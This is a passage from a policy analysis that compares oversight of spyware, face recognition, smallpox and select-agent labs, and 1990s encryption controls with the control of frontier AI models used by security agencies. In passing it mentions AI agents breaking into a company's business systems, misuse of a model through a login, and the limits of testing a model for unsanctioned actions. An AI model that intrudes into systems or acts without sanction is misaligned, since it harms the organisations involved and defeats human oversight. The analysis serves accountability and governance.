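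Before an agency uses such a product, one of six officials named in the order must certify that it passes. They are the defence and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general, and the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the NSA. The agency must then tell the president's national security adviser and normally wait seven days. The same officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Testing, research and cybersecurity work are exempt.

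The order doesn't cover spyware that the government makes itself, or purchases by state and local police, as Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out. Its test for improper use also concerns foreign governments. If the seller had a clean record abroad, the order would not stop an American agency that planned to hack protesters' phones, though the agency would still be subject to the Constitution and surveillance laws.

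### Paragon's tools at ICE

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as the ethical alternative to NSO. TRT World's *ICE now wields Israeli spyware that can hack any phone* reports that Paragon claimed to work only with the United States and allied democracies. Its main product, Graphite, can get into a phone and read encrypted messages without the owner clicking anything.

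This stricter vetting didn't prevent abuse either. In early 2025 WhatsApp found that Graphite users had targeted about 90 people, including journalists and activists, in several countries. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab confirmed infections in Italy. Paragon needed the Italian intelligence agencies' cooperation to find out whether they had used Graphite on a journalist, and says it ended its contract with them after they declined its help.

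Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration quickly froze the contract to check whether it complied with the 2023 order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American private equity firm bought Paragon. A procurement notice shows that the contract closed on 20 January 2026.

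On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved spyware for the agency's investigators. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) presented this as the first sign that ICE was using Paragon's Graphite, but later reporting noted that the letter didn't name the tool. In May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its buyer. The department wouldn't say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party or was using another company's spyware, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

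Lyons defended the purchase by saying that fentanyl is deadly and that traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations use encrypted apps. He promised that ICE's lawyers would be involved and that any use would be constitutional, but he gave no example of a case the spyware had helped with. Representative Summer Lee, one of the members who had written to ICE, complained that he also hadn't said who could become a target or on what legal basis. In July Senator Gary Peters was still asking ICE to explain the purchase, CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reports. In August Wyden and Casar asked for their audit of federal hacking.

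Lyons also wrote that he had certified the tool under the 2023 order, which is the best public evidence that the order still applies. However, the order assigns certification to the homeland security secretary, who can't delegate it. Either the secretary had certified the tool separately, or ICE was not following the order as written. Outsiders can't tell which, because the certifications go to the White House.

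### Clearview's settlement

Clearview has, by its own count, gathered more than 30 billion photographs from news sites, social media and other public pages. Its software turns each face into a set of measurements. When a detective uploads a picture of a suspect, the software returns the faces with the closest measurements. Anyone with this tool could photograph a stranger on a train and find out who she is, which is a good reason not to sell it to the public.

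An Illinois privacy law generally requires companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law and settled in 2022. Clearview had to stop selling most private buyers access to its database, though it may still sell them the matching software without the pictures. It kept government agencies as customers but agreed not to serve Illinois police for a time. According to a Clearview press release, the company admitted no liability and paid only $250,000, mostly for the other side's lawyers.

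The settlement followed the exemptions in the Illinois law, which leaves out government agencies, their contractors and banks. Since banks are exempt too, the exemptions can't have been based purely on danger. Nobody had to show that a police force would use the tool more carefully than a department store. Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories* report that ICE was among Clearview's paying customers in July 2026.

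Clearview defends its tool by saying that it works. In a press release from a later British case, the company claims to have helped solve thousands of cases, including murders, drug trafficking and crimes against children, and identify missing people. It describes its matches as leads that need other evidence. The claim about solved cases is believable, but the company doesn't name the cases or estimate how many the police would have solved anyway.

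### When police trust the match

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in Fargo had run a photograph from the thief's fake identity card through Clearview, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting. Bank records eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

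Fargo police jailed someone over the match, but the software may have been right. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that the police chief at the time later admitted his officers thought it had analysed the banks' security footage, when it had analysed only the photograph on a fake card. He also pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card isn't necessarily the person using it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo, also approved buyers of the software, saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

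Even a very accurate program produces false matches in a database this large. If it confused two different faces only once in 10 million comparisons (an invented rate), a search of 30 billion pictures would still turn up about 3,000 wrong ones. The closest of these could fool a detective, particularly if the culprit isn't in the database.

At least 16 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. Not all of these cases involved Clearview. For example, a county sheriff's system flagged Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had approached a child (Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*). Sixteen is few compared with the thousands of solved cases that Clearview claims, but the true number is probably higher, because an ACLU lawyer says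 that police sometimes deliberately leave AI out of their notes.

American courts have started to limit how police use face recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud, allegedly based on a face recognition match alone. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint says the detective ignored his department's existing policy of treating matches only as leads.

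### Why Europe went after the database

Under European data-protection law, the main issue is how Clearview got the pictures rather than who buys the searches. Measurements of a face are sensitive personal data, and a company generally can't collect them just because a photograph is public. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview on this basis. The EU AI Act now bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, although its national security exemption applies to this ban too.

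Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal reversed both decisions because it thought the regulator had no jurisdiction over a company that served foreign police and security agencies. Selling only to governments therefore protected Clearview from the law until a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction.

Unlike the American settlement, the European approach protects people who never become suspects. But it is hard to enforce, because Clearview's offices, customers and money are mostly in the United States.

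### How far the comparison with AI models holds

| Tool | Who approved the buyer | Who exposed the misuse | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | NSO and Israel's defence ministry | WhatsApp and outside researchers | Blacklist, injunction, about $4 million in damages |
| Graphite in Italy | Paragon | WhatsApp and the Citizen Lab | Paragon ended the contract |
| Clearview in Fargo | Clearview | The arrested woman and her lawyer | Police banned that use; she is suing for $10 million |
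| Mythos at the NSA | Anthropic, later with the government | No misuse is publicly known | – |

In the first three cases, the people who approved the buyer didn't expose the misuse. This is the strongest warning for AI models, because a developer whose model runs on a classified network knows even less about its use than Paragon knew in Italy and has little but a contract to rely on.

Outsiders would also find misuse of an AI model harder to detect. Meta recognised NSO's work by patterns such as how the company registered accounts and which servers it used. A hacking tool that the NSA wrote with Mythos might show no such patterns, and an investigator who found it on a journalist's phone would have no obvious way to connect it to Anthropic.

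The comparison is less fair to the AI companies in other ways. NSO sold a finished tool for breaking into phones to many governments, some of them notorious for repression. Mythos also finds flaws so that people can fix them, so refusing to sell it harms defenders, whereas a ban on Pegasus hardly affects them. One agency in a country with courts and a free press is also easier to monitor than dozens of governments, though ICE's answers to Congress suggest that it isn't much easier.

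The 2023 order probably wouldn't cover the NSA's use of Mythos. It applies to complete commercial products that give remote access to a computer, and a general-purpose model isn't one. An exploit that agency staff wrote with the model's help would most likely count as government-made. Congress or a president could extend the order's better ideas to AI, for example by requiring a named official to certify each risky use and renew any waiver every year.

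But people outside the executive branch would need to read the certificates. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) also criticizes the June order on frontier models for lacking this kind of outside review, since it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

Lipps could at least answer the charges with her bank records, a chance that someone wrongly flagged in a secret search may never get.

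## Pathogens and encryption as technologies kept in state hands

Companies and governments approved spyware buyers one at a time, but governments have also tried to keep a few technologies away from nearly everyone. The restriction on live smallpox virus has mostly held for more than 40 years, while American limits on strong encryption failed during the 1990s. The reasons for the difference help predict how long anyone can restrict a model like Mythos.

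### The two smallpox stores

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. By 1980, when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated, many laboratories had already destroyed their samples or given them up. By the end of 1983 only two were known to hold the virus, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). They were the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose stock moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia. VECTOR had been part of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, so state ownership did not guarantee peaceful use.

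In 1996 the WHO's member states decided to destroy both stocks of the smallpox virus in June 1999, but they later backed away from that decision and have argued about it ever since. Supporters of keeping the virus say researchers still need it to develop drugs and tests. Member states again endorsed keeping it in 2024 and plan another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The committee oversees all research with the live virus and the distribution of its DNA to other scientists.

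Under a 2007 resolution, the WHO must inspect both stores every two years and publish the reports after removing sensitive details. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to the CDC in May 2017. Inspectors examined the stock records and asked to see archived video of staff moving material out of the laboratory, and two of them entered the vault. Two representatives of the Russian store observed the visit, partly to show that both sides got the same treatment. The inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, though trainers hadn't consistently signed off training records. They didn't see anyone at work, because the laboratory was closed for maintenance.

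Some inspections have been late. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none at the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably caused much of the delay. WHO last inspected VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) again found no problem at the CDC that needed immediate correction.

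The official count of two smallpox stores also turned out to be wrong. In 2014 Food and Drug Administration staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that two of them contained live virus. For three decades the US government had held a third stock that no inspector knew about.

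A bigger long-term problem is that the smallpox virus's genetic sequence is public, and guarding the two official stocks works only while they are the only practical source of the virus. In 2018 Canadian researchers published an account of rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Nobody is known to have done this with smallpox, and it would take rare skills. But the WHO secretariat warns that the risk of the disease returning keeps changing as such methods improve, and it wants countries to write its limits on smallpox DNA into their own biosafety rules.

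### Rules that bind government laboratories

The United States has wider rules for "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the letters.

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* applies to any "entity", a term it defines to include federal agencies. A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent. It must name everyone who will have access and describe the planned work and its location, and inspectors visit before it gets a certificate. The FBI checks each person's records, and the approval lasts three years. Government bodies are exempt from the check on the organisation, but their staff are still checked. Laboratories must also keep inventories, get permission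 before transferring an agent, and report any theft, loss or release immediately.

The Federal Select Agent Program reported that at the end of 2024 it covered 230 organisations, about 30 of them federal, and 8,902 approved people. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, a category that includes exposing a worker to an agent. That is roughly one release for every 33 approved people, although none made anyone ill. The government vets these professionals and inspects their work, yet they still have frequent small accidents. Reporting the accidents at least lets regulators see how often they happen.

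### Live anthrax from an Army laboratory

In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax spores in a shipment from the US Army that should have contained only dead ones. The material came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which killed spores with gamma radiation and sent them to laboratories developing tests and other defences. Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and certified every one as dead. When it retested the 33 it still had, 17 contained live spores, according to the US Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015).

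An early Pentagon review counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores, but the final count was 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports 575 shipments. The concentrations were low, and the Army concluded that the public had not been at risk.

Investigators couldn't identify a single cause. The radiation didn't reliably kill every spore, and Dugway's tests could miss the survivors, partly because they covered only a sample of each batch. In a hypothetical batch with ten live spores, testing 5% of the material would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The only way to be certain that a batch is dead is to test all of it, which uses it up. Tests of AI models have a similar limit, because a few hundred clean runs can't prove that a model will never take an unsanctioned action.

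The Pentagon's reviewers thought in July that the staff had followed their own protocols, which were faulty, Inside Defense reported. The Army's December investigation, however, found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the certificates, and that managers had played down earlier accidents or blamed outsiders.

Inspectors had visited Dugway without finding any of this. They came every two or three years and announced their visits, so laboratories could prepare and cut back on risky work beforehand. They read procedures and looked at the building, but they didn't review how staff made the product. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that some military laboratories had been inspected irregularly or not at all.

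The inspection system still had power over the Army. After investigators found contamination outside a containment area in August 2015, the CDC, a civilian agency, suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax and then for every other select agent. No civilian regulator is known to have comparable power over the NSA's use of Mythos.

### Why strong encryption did not stay restricted

An encryption program scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, so longer keys are safer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and nobody could try every 128-bit key.

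In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it within the country, but exporting it required a licence, and ordinary software generally got one only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The controls existed because strong encryption would stop the NSA from reading foreign communications, which was its job. But others could soon break 40-bit encryption too. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, mostly using spare time on ordinary workstations.

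In April 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design that would encrypt phone calls but let the government decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves. Each call would begin with a block of data that identified the chip and helped investigators recover the key for that call.

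In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the block of data meant to give investigators access to Clipper-encrypted calls. A user could generate random blocks until one passed the check, which would take about 65,000 tries on average, and then use the chip's full encryption while investigators got nothing useful. Clipper was also voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted a phone to which the government held the keys. By 1996 the proposal had effectively been abandoned.

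Meanwhile, the export rules were becoming hard to defend in court. The State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Prosecutors kept Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread abroad through the internet, under criminal investigation for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

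Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules before they did. Another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but no final judgment struck down the export controls as a whole.

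The government loosened its controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and made it easy to publish source code.

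The restriction on encryption failed mainly because there was no physical material to lock up. The methods were in academic journals, and a good programmer could turn them into software that cost nothing to copy. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. American rules couldn't stop their sale. Demand was also enormous because people needed encryption to shop and bank online, whereas hardly anyone has a legitimate everyday use for smallpox.

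The limits also damaged ordinary security, because companies either made two versions of their products or gave everyone the weak one. Some of the weak code outlasted the rules by 15 years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using old "export-grade" keys, which they could break with about $100 of rented computing. The flaw, called FREAK, affected a large share of secure websites, including the NSA's public site.

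The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, perhaps by several years, which probably let the NSA read more messages in the meantime. Officials were right that criminals and foreign governments would use strong encryption. But the people who most wanted to hide from the NSA could get foreign products or PGP, while ordinary customers mostly used whatever encryption came with their browser.

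### Where AI models fall between the two

| | Smallpox virus | Strong encryption in the 1990s | The most capable AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | Only with a live sample and a specialised laboratory | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, if they get the weights |
| Can others make it independently, and how soon? | Not known to have happened, but becoming easier | Yes, and they already had | Yes, within months for a few rich companies |
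| Can anyone count the holdings? | Mostly, apart from forgotten vials | No | Partly, until a developer publishes the weights |
| Do the rules bind the state? | Yes | No, they restricted exporters | Barely, because security agencies are exempt from most AI rules |
| Who inspects? | The WHO and American regulators | Nobody | Government testers examine some models; no outside inspector of the NSA's use is publicly known |

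The case for treating model weights like a pathogen is that the strongest models' weights exist in few places. Only a handful of companies can afford to train such models, and they keep the weights in guarded data centres. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could switch them off for every customer, which nobody could have done with PGP. The AI agents that broke into Anthropic's business systems in October didn't reach the weights, and no theft of a Mythos model's weights is publicly known.

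This suggests parts of the select-agent system could work for AI. A regulator could require every holder of the most capable weights, including the NSA, to register each copy, name the people with access and report losses. The vials from the 1950s show why the register would need to be thorough. Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep some without safeguards for testing, so the most dangerous copy might be one nobody is using.

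Counting files is less likely to reveal a theft than counting vials, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Inspectors would have to check the access logs and the data leaving the building. They should also arrive unannounced and watch people work, which the inspectors at Dugway didn't do.

Guarding the weights also doesn't stop someone with a login from using the model, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview in April. Unlike a virus kept in a freezer, a model can do a lot of harm without its weights leaving the data centre.

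The encryption comparison becomes more convincing as competitors catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up in one British test, and a rough estimate from June put the best open models less than a year behind. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July attack on its systems because the safeguards on commercial models hindered the work. Restrictions had also led legitimate users to foreign products in the 1990s, when companies outside the United States bought encryption elsewhere because American firms couldn't sell it to them.

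Imitating a frontier model is much harder than writing an encryption program. It takes a great deal of money, specialised chips and an experienced team, so governments can name most of the likely imitators and may be able to slow some of them down. Developers can also look for attempts to copy a model's abilities through its answers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Courts may also be more sympathetic to restrictions. A company that wanted to publish its weights could use Bernstein's argument, but a huge file of numbers that no human can read is a weaker example of speech than source code.

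On this evidence, a new frontier model starts out fairly similar to the smallpox stocks and becomes more like encryption within about a year, once others can build equally capable models. Keeping the model from the public makes sense mainly before then.

The rules for agencies don't need to expire when the public gets an equally good model, because the NSA's copy could still read a population's messages or stray into a hospital's network. A dangerous thing can be common and the state's handling of it can still need inspection. The select-agent rules, for example, cover government laboratories even for anthrax, which occurs naturally in soil.
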